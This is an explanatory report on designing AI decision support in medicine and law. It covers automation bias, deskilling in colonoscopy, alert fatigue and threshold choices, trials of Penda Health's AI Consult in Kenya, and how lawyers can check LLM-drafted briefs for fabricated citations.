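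Changing the form of the advice can have a similar effect without taking extra time. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased system recommended what to do, they chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same system only flagged a feature of the case instead of recommending an action, their decisions remained unbiased. However, advice that is this easy to disregard may also be disregarded when it is good.

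### When the extra time is worth it

Suppose a radiologist reads 100 scans a day, and the software is wrong about five of them. A 30-second step before each piece of advice takes her 50 minutes a day. If the step reduces how often she follows wrong advice by 16 percentage points, as in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, it prevents 0.8 mistakes a day. But if it also makes her reject 1% of the 95 correct recommendations, it adds 0.95 mistakes a day, which makes her slightly less accurate overall.

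The result changes if the hospital can target the step. Suppose that 20 of the scans are of a type the software often gets wrong, and that they account for three of its five errors. Using the step only on these scans takes ten minutes, prevents about 0.5 mistakes and adds about 0.2. The more accurate a system is, the more important it is to limit the step to cases where the system's advice is often wrong or where a mistake would do lasting harm. The step makes little sense when a delay is dangerous, as with a stroke, or when the user has no information of her own to think about.

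Even a well-placed step can turn into a habit of clicking through. Buçinca and colleagues' participants needed about 15 minutes for the whole experiment, and Everett and colleagues' sessions lasted an hour, so neither study could show what happens after six months. A hospital can look for several signs in its logs:

- Users enter first answers faster than anyone could read the case.
- More and more first answers are "normal", or whatever value the form starts with.
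- Users accept the advice the moment the delay ends.
- First answers become less accurate while final answers stay the same.

To prevent some of this, the form shouldn't have a default answer, because a hurried user will leave it unchanged. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, every finding started at "no". If users still click through, the hospital should limit the step to fewer cases or remove it, because a step that everyone ignores wastes time and leaves a false record that the user thought independently.

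### Do users lose skill?

The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish centres that had started using AI software to mark possible growths. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. According to Sánchez, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

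This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, explains that after AI was introduced, the date of the examination determined whether doctors used it. They therefore probably didn't reserve it for certain patients. But Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes in Science Media Centre Spain that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer adenomas even if AI had never been introduced. Allan Tucker, another professor of AI, adds in Science Media Centre Spain that the study covered only one AI system and that the endoscopy department underwent other major changes.

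The researchers reply in The Hospitalist that the rate fell in several centres and among most of the doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They also found a larger drop in centres that had started with higher rates, but this is weak support because a rate that was high partly by luck would tend to fall anyway.

Another figure from the study makes a change in workload or patients more plausible. Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* (2025) reports that the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with AI, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Loss of skill could explain both figures only if the AI helped too little to make up for it, whereas a busier schedule would explain both directly.

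A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of patients in whom the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
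|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After they stopped using it, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. Six of the 13 doctors found polyps less often than before they had AI, five more often, and two about as often.

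Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once people work without AI again. That would reassure doctors who give up the software, but most hospitals intend to keep it, and their doctors would be in the same position as the Polish doctors whenever it fails.

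The Norwegian trial also can't rule out a substantial loss. For the experienced doctors, its results are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial counted only polyps of 5 mm or more, so it could have missed a decline in finding smaller ones. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the trial, so their improvement could have masked a loss. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same problem with a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unaided detection rates held steady after AI was introduced.

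People may also learn a system's mistakes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants sorted images in an invented diagnostic task with help from an AI that made a consistent error. They kept making the same error when they later worked without the AI.

Worry about skills is widespread in law, but *Augmenting Legal Work* (Bell, Schneiders and colleagues, 2026) reports a lack of research on how generative AI affects legal training and the maintenance of expertise. It also notes that firms have traditionally trained juniors on repetitive work that AI can now do. A before-and-after comparison like the Polish study could detect an expert losing a skill but not a junior failing to develop one. A firm would have to compare juniors trained with AI to juniors trained without it to measure the effect on juniors.

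### Keeping users in practice

None of these studies tested a remedy, so the case for each rests on how it should work and what it costs.

**Periodic unaided cases** give users practice and show how well they do without the system, but patients may lose the benefit of its help. In the Norwegian trial, AI helped less experienced doctors find polyps in about eight more patients out of every 100, a benefit that would be lost on an unaided day. Patients of experienced doctors had no measurable benefit to lose, but those doctors probably need the practice less. For scans and legal research, users can instead practice on recorded cases with known results, without withholding AI help from real patients or clients. Recorded cases are less useful for colonoscopy, where the doctor also has to steer the instrument.

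Sánchez proposes regular audits of unaided competence, which need many cases. A hospital would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies before and 800 after to show that a fall from 28% to 22% was probably not due to chance. No doctor in the Norwegian trial did more than 325 in one phase, so an audit of live cases can monitor a department but not an individual doctor. A set of difficult recorded cases could reveal more with fewer cases.

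Having users judge each case before they see the system's advice gives them regular practice without depriving any patient of the system's help. It also produces a continuous record of their unaided accuracy, which reduces the need for separate audits. The main weakness is that users who know advice is coming may put less effort into their first answer, so a decline in accuracy could reflect less effort rather than less skill. Recording a few cases without any advice would help distinguish the two. Judging first doesn't suit software that marks growths on live video, because the user has no time to answer before the marks appear.

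People need **feedback on outcomes** to learn from practice, but it is often late or incomplete. A doctor learns from a laboratory report whether the growth she removed was an adenoma, but not which growths she overlooked. A judge can't find out what the defendants she detained would have done if released. Independent checks, such as a biopsy or a later scan, are a better source of feedback than comparisons with the system's answers, because users would learn the system's mistakes from those comparisons along with its correct answers. In a law firm, a junior lawyer could research a question before opening the tool, then compare her list of cases with the tool's list and with the cases that the opposing side and the court eventually cited.

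## Keeping alerts and workload within what users can handle

Judging a case before seeing the system's advice takes time, and so does reading an alert. A design team needs to know how much work the system already causes before adding either, because users who can't keep up start skipping steps, often without telling anyone.

### Measuring workload

Time on task is the easiest measure to get, since most record systems log when a user opens and closes a case. But the logged time includes waiting and phone calls as well as thinking. Testers should also count interruptions, preferably per hour, because ten alerts in one busy hour probably do more harm than ten spread over a shift.

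Neither measure shows how hard the work felt, which is why researchers also use the NASA Task Load Index. Its overall score, as NASA explains, is a weighted average of six ratings. To set the weights, the user compares the six factors in pairs and picks the one that mattered more, which makes 15 choices. Suppose a doctor gives these ratings out of 100, where a high rating for performance means that she thinks she did badly:

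| Factor | Rating | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 |
| Time pressure | 80 | 4 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 |
| Frustration | 50 | 2 |
| Performance | 30 | 1 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 |

Her weighted score is 980 ÷ 15, or about 65, but the unweighted average of her six ratings is 50. Many researchers skip the weights or change the questions, so scores often can't be compared across studies.

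The separate ratings can be more useful than the total. In *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* (2026), clinicians answered a five-question version after assessing patients. Their average was 3.5 out of 6 with an AI report and 3.9 with ordinary referral information. They felt less hurried with the AI report, but their ratings of how hard they worked and how successful they felt did not differ significantly. Users know whether they have the AI, and may report less effort because they expect it to help.

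### Where a system adds work

A decision support system gives its users more to read, check, dismiss and document, and each of these needs its own measure.

Users can keep their reading short if the system lets them choose the kind of feedback they get. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that when clinicians in Kenya could choose between kinds of AI feedback, they picked a one-paragraph summary in 61% of requests and a version several paragraphs long in 15%.

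**Checking** is harder to measure. None of the 21 studies that Gong and colleagues reviewed used a validated questionnaire for it. They also cite a test of software for prostate scans that improved diagnosis but did not reduce the radiologists' workload. (Checking drafts written by an LLM raises problems of its own.)

Alerts probably burden clinicians more by disrupting their attention than by taking up their time, since each alert interrupts another task and most turn out not to matter. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) reports that a typical primary care clinician received more than 4,000 reminders and almost 1,000 drug alerts a year. If dismissing each one takes five seconds, that comes to about seven hours a year, which is bearable.

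Users have more to document when the software's advice depends on what they type. Frequent small tasks can also take more time in total than large ones. Xi (2026), in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, summarises a study in which physicians corrected AI drafts. Messages about clinical interpretation each took the longest to correct, but scheduling corrections were so frequent that they took the most time overall. Testers should therefore multiply the time each task takes by how often it occurs.

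### Why users stop responding

Alert fatigue is the decline in users' attention to warnings when many prove unimportant. Doctors override more than 90% of drug allergy alerts, according to *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a 2018 review. That figure alone doesn't prove fatigue, because a doctor may have a good reason to override an alert, such as when the patient has taken the drug for years without trouble. Fatigue is a problem when users also dismiss correct alerts.

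Ancker and colleagues used records from 112 clinicians in New York to test two explanations for why clinicians disregard alerts. Clinicians might be overloaded, with more alerts than they have the time or attention to sort, or desensitised, responding less to an alert the longer they have had it. The results favoured overload. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw in a year made no difference, and responses to six new reminders did not decline over time.

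If the first of these results reflects cause and effect, adding reminders can reduce the total number that clinicians accept. A clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 25% of them accepts an average of 0.75 per visit. With five reminders, her acceptance rate would fall to 25% × 0.7 × 0.7 = 12%, or about 0.6 per visit. But the researchers compared different clinicians, and those with more reminders may have differed in ways that weren't recorded. Clinicians may also become desensitised to some alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

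Removing repeated alerts is a good first step because it takes little effort and seldom hides anything new. Some hospitals need to go further. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) describes a medical centre where a new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with stricter criteria, which cut alerts by 75%.

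### Setting the threshold

The alert threshold is how likely a problem has to be before the software alerts the user. Suppose clinicians make a serious error in 50 of 1,000 visits, and a design team is choosing between two thresholds.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 80% of 50 = 40 | 70% of 50 = 35 |
| False alarms | 10% of 950 = 95 | 2% of 950 = 19 |
| All alerts | 135 | 54 |
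| Share of alerts that are true | 30% | 65% |
| Share of true alerts that users act on (assumed) | 50% | 90% |
| Errors corrected | 20 | About 31 |

Setting A catches more errors, but B leads to more corrections. This result depends on assuming that users respond much less often to A's alerts. If they acted on 90% of true alerts under both settings, they would correct 36 errors with A and about 31 with B. If they acted on 90% of true alerts under B, A would lead to more corrections if they acted on more than 79% of its true alerts.

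In this example, if A catches everything that B catches, its 81 extra alerts find only five more errors, so users have to deal with about 15 false alarms for each additional error found. Some users will also act on false alarms. If they act on half of A's false alarms, they change about 48 decisions that contained no serious error, compared with 17 if they act on 90% of B's. Such a change may be a harmless blood test, or it may be stopping a drug that the patient needs.

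To test the assumption, a hospital can randomly assign clinicians to A or B for several months, because fatigue may take more than a week to develop. Reviewers who don't know which setting each clinician used then decide which visits contained a serious error and whether the clinician corrected it. Counting clicks on "accept" isn't enough, because a user can accept an alert and change nothing.

A setting that works in one place may fail in another where errors are rarer. If a law firm's citation checker had the same error rates as setting A, and ten of 1,000 citations were false, it would flag eight of the false citations and 99 genuine ones. Only 7% of its alerts would be correct, so lawyers would soon learn to ignore it.

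A team can also combine settings. The software could interrupt users with B's 54 alerts and show the other 81 as an icon that users can open if they have time.

### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses this kind of graded design. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year of supervised practice. Its decision support system, AI Consult, is an LLM inside the electronic patient record.

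In the first version, from 2024, clinicians had to click a button to get advice. Obong'o and colleagues found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. But clinicians tended not to ask when they felt confident about a case, so the tool couldn't help with mistakes they didn't suspect.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the second version, which runs without a request. Whenever the clinician leaves one of the main fields in the record (the patient's complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medication), the software sends what she has written so far to the model. The response has one of three colours:

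- **Green** is a tick that means the model found no concerns.
- **Yellow** is a bell for moderate concerns, which she can open or ignore.
- **Red** is a pop-up for serious concerns. She has to read and acknowledge it before she can continue, but she doesn't have to change her decision.

Much of the tuning concerned timing. Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan, and it was awkward to take it back. In another early version, acknowledging a red alert triggered the next check before the clinician had finished typing, which caused a series of pointless pop-ups. Penda later added the green tick because without it clinicians waited in case an alert was still coming. Responses slowed when the tool went live, and engineers had to bring the average response time back below three seconds.

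Penda set the thresholds by giving the model written examples of each colour. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, trigger a red alert because a clinician can't assess a patient properly without them. At first, gaps in the patient's history triggered too many red alerts. The gaps were real, but to fill them all, clinicians would have had to drastically change how they wrote their notes, so Penda made that rule more lenient. It also stopped the model from asking for tests that the clinics don't offer.

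Good alerts did little to change what clinicians did until Penda also encouraged and coached them to use the tool. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", where the last check of some part of the visit still produced a red alert. For clinicians without the tool, the software ran in "shadow mode", logging alerts without showing them. In the first weeks, clinicians left 35% to 40% of visits in red whether or not they could see the alerts. Penda then appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually, and showed them how their own rates compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. The clinicians who had ignored the most alerts improved at first but slipped back towards the end of the study.

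Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits with a red alert on the first check also fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that they learned from the alerts. They may have learned to practice better medicine, or in part to write notes that avoid red alerts.

### Fewer errors, but no clear benefit to patients

Korom and colleagues compared nearly 40,000 visits to 106 clinicians in early 2025, about half of whom had AI Consult. Physicians reviewed the notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing which group each came from. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI Consult group. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in that group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

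Visits took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. For a clinician who sees 30 patients, that would add more than an hour and a half a day. The extra time was concentrated in visits with many checks, where treatment errors also fell most, so clinicians probably spent much of it responding to the tool. Some clinicians complained about unnecessary alerts, including red ones for injections they had already justified in the notes.

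A later trial of the same tool ran from April to July 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with the same symptoms, an unplanned referral or a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread differently across clinics. One clinic, for example, treated 23% of the AI group's patients and only 9% of the other group's.

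The trial did find better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds that a treatment plan got a higher rating were 1.7 times as high with AI. The median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups, though the full data suggest that consultations were slightly longer with AI.

These results are compatible with the earlier study because most of the errors counted in that study did not lead to treatment failure. Going by the reported reductions, Korom and colleagues' reviewers found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 50% with it, yet only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Many errors, such as an unnecessary antibiotic or missing advice about follow-up, don't make someone visibly worse within two weeks. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, also says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical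 support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have conditions that get better on their own.

The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Its planners chose a sample that could detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. If treatment errors cause half of all failures and the tool prevents 13% of those, the rate would fall only from 2.0% to 1.87%, or about one fewer failure per 1,000 patients. The trial's results are compatible with a benefit of that size and also with no benefit.

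Two other differences may have contributed. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool, whereas the earlier study's results were better after Penda began its coaching. Some officers in the trial's control group had probably learned from AI Consult during the earlier study, which ended four days before the trial began.

Part of the earlier result may reflect better documentation rather than better decisions. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, and reviewers in both studies saw only the written record, so they could have mistaken a well-documented decision for a better one. In the earlier study, two physicians who rated the same visit also agreed only moderately well about whether it contained an error. The tool probably improved some decisions as well as the notes, but the size of that improvement is uncertain.

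In the invented example of two settings, users acted on 90% of true alerts because there were few false ones. In the trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 of AI Consult's red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice completely in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%. Accurate alerts can therefore still get a weak response, so a team should measure the response before relying on a figure like 90%.

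A green tick was not strong evidence of good care either, although it did indicate lower risk. In the earlier study, reviewers found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red alert for treatment, 54% of those that ended with yellow and 34% of those that ended with green.

### Use over a shift

A whole-day average can hide the hours when users ignore a system. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week *Nature Medicine* study of SHAKED, a system that combines several LLMs, in a busy emergency department. The study covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the system. Experts rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate, but use fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Patients in both units stayed an average of 4.9 hours.

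Each additional hour on shift reduced the odds that a doctor opened the system by 28%. If that rate held steady, a doctor who opened it for 70% of patients at the start of her shift would open it for 39% after four hours and 14% after eight.

Yesil blames tiredness, but other explanations are possible. The department may have been busier later in the shift, or doctors may have handed over more cases and started fewer. Their odds of using the system were also about three times as high for radiology consultations, so they may have been saving it for cases where it helped most. Ancker and colleagues found that the amount of work didn't matter, but this isn't evidence against tiredness, because they counted patients per year, not hours into a shift.

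The decline is a particular risk for systems that users have to open. Software that runs automatically, like AI Consult's second version, avoids that problem, but tired users can still dismiss its alerts unread. A hospital can check for this by plotting the response to true alerts for each hour of the shift. If the response drops late at night, the hospital could hold minor alerts until morning and also send urgent ones to a second person. There is little evidence so far for either remedy.

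### Who sets the threshold and who bears the cost

Choosing an alert threshold means deciding how many false alarms are acceptable for each additional error caught. Accuracy figures aren't enough to make that decision, because missed errors and false alarms harm different people. A missed error harms the patient, while false alarms take up users' time and keep other patients waiting. Developers have a reason to prefer too many alerts, since a missed case may lead to a lawsuit and an unnecessary alert almost never does.

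The hospital or clinic should therefore make the choice itself, with the people who will receive the alerts and with patients. Penda's clinicians had a real influence on the thresholds, but Korom and colleagues don't mention consulting patients about them. Making the rule on patient histories more lenient was sensible, because clinicians would otherwise have ignored the alerts, but it also meant accepting that some gaps would go unflagged. A clinic that makes such a choice should record it and the reasons for it, so that someone can revisit it when circumstances change.

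Nurses are often the ones who respond to alerts. Wells and Park (2026), in *AI Comes for Nursing*, describe a night nurse who is with one patient when a remote "virtual nurse" sends her to another who is at risk of falling. The nurse is a fictional composite of real nurses' experiences, so the story doesn't show how common this is. But it shows that the alert also burdens the patient whose care she interrupts, which a count of false alarms would leave out.

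Sending alerts to someone other than ward staff can help. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study of alerts sent directly to a hospital's emergency team. Fewer inpatients died after the change, though other changes at the hospital could have contributed. The team also got more calls, so a hospital that copies this design has to account for the team's workload as well as the ward's.

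Logging alerts without showing them, known as shadow mode, may withhold a warning that could help a patient. During Penda's 2025 study, a young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician in the group without the tool. The software had logged several red alerts recommending closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician couldn't see them. The argument for shadow mode is that nobody yet knew whether the alerts did more good than harm, and that these patients got the same care as they would have without a study. In the group with the tool, an infant with low oxygen also died despite red alerts, which the clinician may not have seen, so a visible alert would not necessarily have saved the first patient. Still, a study can have a doctor review the most serious hidden alerts within minutes and step in if necessary. This would slightly weaken the comparison between the groups,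 but that seems acceptable when a life may be at stake.

Pressure to respond to alerts can encourage clinicians to follow bad advice. Penda's comparisons between colleagues worked, but they rewarded clinicians for clearing red alerts, whether or not the alerts were right. The trial's expert panel judged 4% of the red alerts it reviewed to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and a clinician who wants a good score has a reason to follow those too. It would be safer to score a sample of responses that reviewers have checked, and to give credit for rejecting bad advice.

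If a system saves time, someone has to decide who gets it. A tool that saves three minutes on each of 20 patients frees an hour a day. The hospital could give every patient three more minutes, add four 15-minute appointments or let staff go home on time. People on a waiting list have a good claim to that hour. But four more patients bring more alerts and notes, and users lose the spare time they need to check the tool's advice. An alert threshold the hospital tested with 20 patients a day may no longer work with 24.

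Staff may not notice any time saved. Overton (2026), in *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times*, reports that clinicians given AI drafts did as much work after hours as before. When a system adds time, as AI Consult did in the 2025 study, the schedule has to allow for it, or clinicians will make up the time by skipping breaks or rushing the next patient. Before installation, a hospital can agree with its staff on how to divide any time saved or added, and later check appointment and login records to see whether it kept to the agreement.

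## Making generated text quick to check

An LLM can draft a legal brief in minutes, but the time saved depends on how long the lawyer takes to check it. Some errors are much easier to find than others.

An error of commission is something wrong in the text, such as an invented case, an altered quotation or a misdescribed ruling. A lawyer can find it by comparing the text with its source. An error of omission is something missing from the text, such as a controlling case, meaning a decision that the court has to follow. Reading the draft won't reveal it, because a draft without that case can look complete. (Skitka used the same terms for mistakes that users make with automation. In this section they mean mistakes in the text.)

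### How often the text is wrong

In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer asked ChatGPT for supporting authority and filed six cases that didn't exist. When nobody could find them, he filed copies of the decisions, which were fake too, as Paykin (2026) recounts in *Is This AI Rule Necessary?*

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with such material. It grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal AI company Vaquill. Williams cites a slightly higher, undated count from the same database.

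Charlotin notes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database leaves out fake citations that no court has linked to AI, so these counts are too low. They also can't be used to calculate how often AI gets citations wrong, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings contained no errors. Some of the growth probably comes from wider use of AI.

Tests give a better idea of error rates. *Who Checks the Citations?* tested eight ChatGPT models on 92 legal drafting tasks and looked up more than 8,000 citations. The earliest models fabricated about 25% of their citations and the best version of GPT-4o from 2024 fabricated 1.23%, but the rate rose again to 6.57% in GPT-5.1, from late 2025. These rates cover only citations that lead to no case or to a different one, not citations of real cases that don't support the point. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones,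 which take longer to check.

Commercial legal research tools search a database of real documents before they answer, which should reduce made-up content. The usual figure, still cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), is that 17% to 33% of their answers contain an error. But it comes from a study that first appeared in 2024, so the versions tested are now more than two years old. The study also counted answers with incorrect or unsupported statements, so its figures aren't comparable with the share of citations that are fake. The newest tests cover general-purpose models, so they don't show how well the current Westlaw and Lexis tools perform.

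### What lawyers have to check

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) is the main national guidance on lawyers' use of generative AI. As Williams describes it, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and can't do, and may draw on other people's expertise to get it. They also have to verify the tool's output, but how thoroughly depends on the tool and the task. Lawyers may check less if their earlier testing of a tool gives them good grounds to rely on it.

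New York's Part 161, in force since June 2026, allows lawyers and litigants to use AI in court papers and doesn't require them to disclose it. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) lets each court adopt a stricter model rule. Under that rule, anyone who signs an AI-assisted paper, including a person without a lawyer, certifies that they have checked it themselves and that none of its cases, statutes or other content is invented.

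The certification concerns errors in what a brief says, so a brief that leaves out the controlling case could pass it, although the lawyer might still breach the general duty of competence. Omissions are a practical problem in New York. *AI and the Courts* (Lebovits, 2026), written by a New York judge, lists among the signs of AI-generated work "jurisdictional slippage", such as ignoring a controlling New York appellate decision or applying another state's standard of review.

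Williams argues that these duties depend on evidence that doesn't exist. To decide how much checking is enough, a lawyer would need to know how often a tool fails at a given task, how serious the failures are and how likely a reviewer is to notice them. Existing studies measure only how often tools fail, and only for a few tools at one point in time. Without this evidence, courts and bar associations prescribe procedures such as training, written policies, pilot projects and human review. A signature then shows that someone reviewed the document, but not that they reviewed it well. Under the guidance, legal aid organisations should also track their own error rates, although they have little time or expertise for it.

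In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), one of Williams's examples, a lawyer filed invented material even though the firm's written policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently. Williams points out that the policy didn't specify how much verification was enough. That seems a weak explanation in this case, because even a brief check of each citation should expose an invented one. The case is better evidence that a written policy doesn't make people check.

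The main reply to Williams is that lawyers have a duty to verify generated text regardless of its error rate. Lebovits notes that judges have long relied on first drafts from clerks and interns, who sometimes make mistakes, and that a judge has to verify the work whether a person or a machine helped. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court imposed $10,000 in sanctions over fabricated quotations and authorities, and warned that lawyers must personally read what they cite.

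This reply is convincing for invented cases, since a lawyer can look up every citation without knowing how many are likely to be fake, but less so for omissions and subtle misreadings. Lawyers don't have time to redo all the research behind every draft, so they need to know where the tool tends to fail in order to choose what to check most carefully. Opinion 512 makes the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task, so lawyers can't apply it well without evidence about where the tool fails.

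### The verification-value paradox

Suppose an LLM drafts a brief with 30 citations, each with an independent 2% chance of being fabricated. The chance of at least one fake is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. If the lawyer looks up every citation and catches 95% of the fakes, the chance that at least one gets through falls to about 3%. With the fabrication rates from *Who Checks the Citations?*, the chance of at least one fake before checking would be 31% for the GPT-4o version and 87% for GPT-5.1.

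In practice, errors probably cluster, for example in obscure areas of law. Fewer briefs would contain a fake citation than if errors were independent, but those that did would tend to contain several, as in *Mata*.

Spot-checking citations isn't enough, because a single invented case in a brief can lead to sanctions. A lawyer who looks up only ten of the 30 citations still has a 34% chance of filing a fake one. Sampling is better suited to document review, where it can show that the software misses an acceptably small share of documents.

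At three minutes per citation, checking all 30 citations takes 90 minutes. If the LLM saved two hours of drafting, the net saving is 30 minutes. Checking 40 citations would take the full two hours. Newer models tend to cite more cases, which reduces the saving.

*The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025) argues that the more efficient AI makes legal work, the more lawyers need to check its output by hand, so its net value to them is often negligible. Part of the reason is that mistakes do clients more harm as lawyers come to trust the tools more. Yuvaraj's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025) presents the idea as a hypothesis, not a measured result.

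*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), an article on the Canadian legal site Slaw, objects that verification was always part of a lawyer's job. Lawyers already check expert reports and junior colleagues' memos, and no data show that checking a case takes longer when AI found it. A lawyer replies in the comments that checking obviously takes longer when the case is invented, because someone can search for a long time before concluding that it doesn't exist.

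Both sides have a point. A lawyer who found the 30 cases by hand would also have had to read them, so only the extra checking should count against the AI. Ruling out invented cases is extra work, but it may not take long. The example has 0.6 fakes per brief on average, so if ruling one out takes 20 minutes, that adds 12 minutes. Looking for missing cases could take far longer, because it means repeating the research. Neither side offers timings, so it's unclear how often the paradox holds. Firms could find out by timing their own work.

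The result also depends on design. If the interface cuts each check from three minutes to one, the lawyer keeps 90 of the 120 minutes saved. But faster checks may miss more fakes. If she catches only 80% of them, the chance of filing one rises from 3% to 11%. A firm therefore has to measure both checking time and the share of errors caught.

### Which interface feature finds which error

| Feature | Errors it helps to find | What it can miss |
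|---|---|---|
| Link to the exact passage | Invented cases, wrong page numbers | Anything the lawyer doesn't click on |
| Quotation beside the claim | Misquotations, misdescribed rulings | Context outside the quotation |
| Automatic citation check | Invented cases, case names that don't match the citation | Real cases that don't support the claim, if it only looks up citations |
| Marks on unsupported statements | Claims that the source contradicts or doesn't contain | Plausible claims that sound like the source |
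| Separate search for what is missing | Missing authorities | Cases that both searches overlook |

**Links and quotations** help a lawyer check a claim faster. Some of the lawyers interviewed by Han and colleagues found tracing an AI's citations slower than checking by hand. A link should open the decision at the right paragraph, because a link to the first page of a 40-page decision saves little time. Putting the quotation beside the claim removes the need to click, which matters because a busy lawyer may not open 30 links.

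The software should copy the quotation directly from the stored decision. If an LLM writes it out, it can alter a word or invent the whole passage, and the lawyer would be checking one piece of generated text against another. The display should also show the surrounding paragraph and whether the passage comes from the majority or from a dissenting judge, since a dissent isn't the law. LLMs can confuse the two. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave seven models claims that contradicted a court decision. Average accuracy was lowest, at 86%, on claims that credited the majority's ruling to a dissent or the reverse.

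**Automatic citation checks** work best on the simplest errors. Ordinary software can look up a volume and page number in a database and compare the case name, without an LLM. Finding misquotations and misdescribed rulings is harder. *Who Checks the Citations?* planted errors in excerpts from real briefs, added LLM-written summaries of rulings, and had AI agents use legal databases and the web to look for mistakes.

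| Agent | Share of errors found | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% |

About a quarter of the citations in the full dataset contained an error, far more than in most real briefs, so false flags would be an even bigger problem in practice. If the agents flagged correct citations at roughly the same rate, a brief with 30 citations would get about 12 false flags from GPT-5 and two from Claude Code. GPT-5's 12 would be enough to make lawyers stop reading the flags. Claude Code's two seem tolerable, but it also missed more than a third of the errors.

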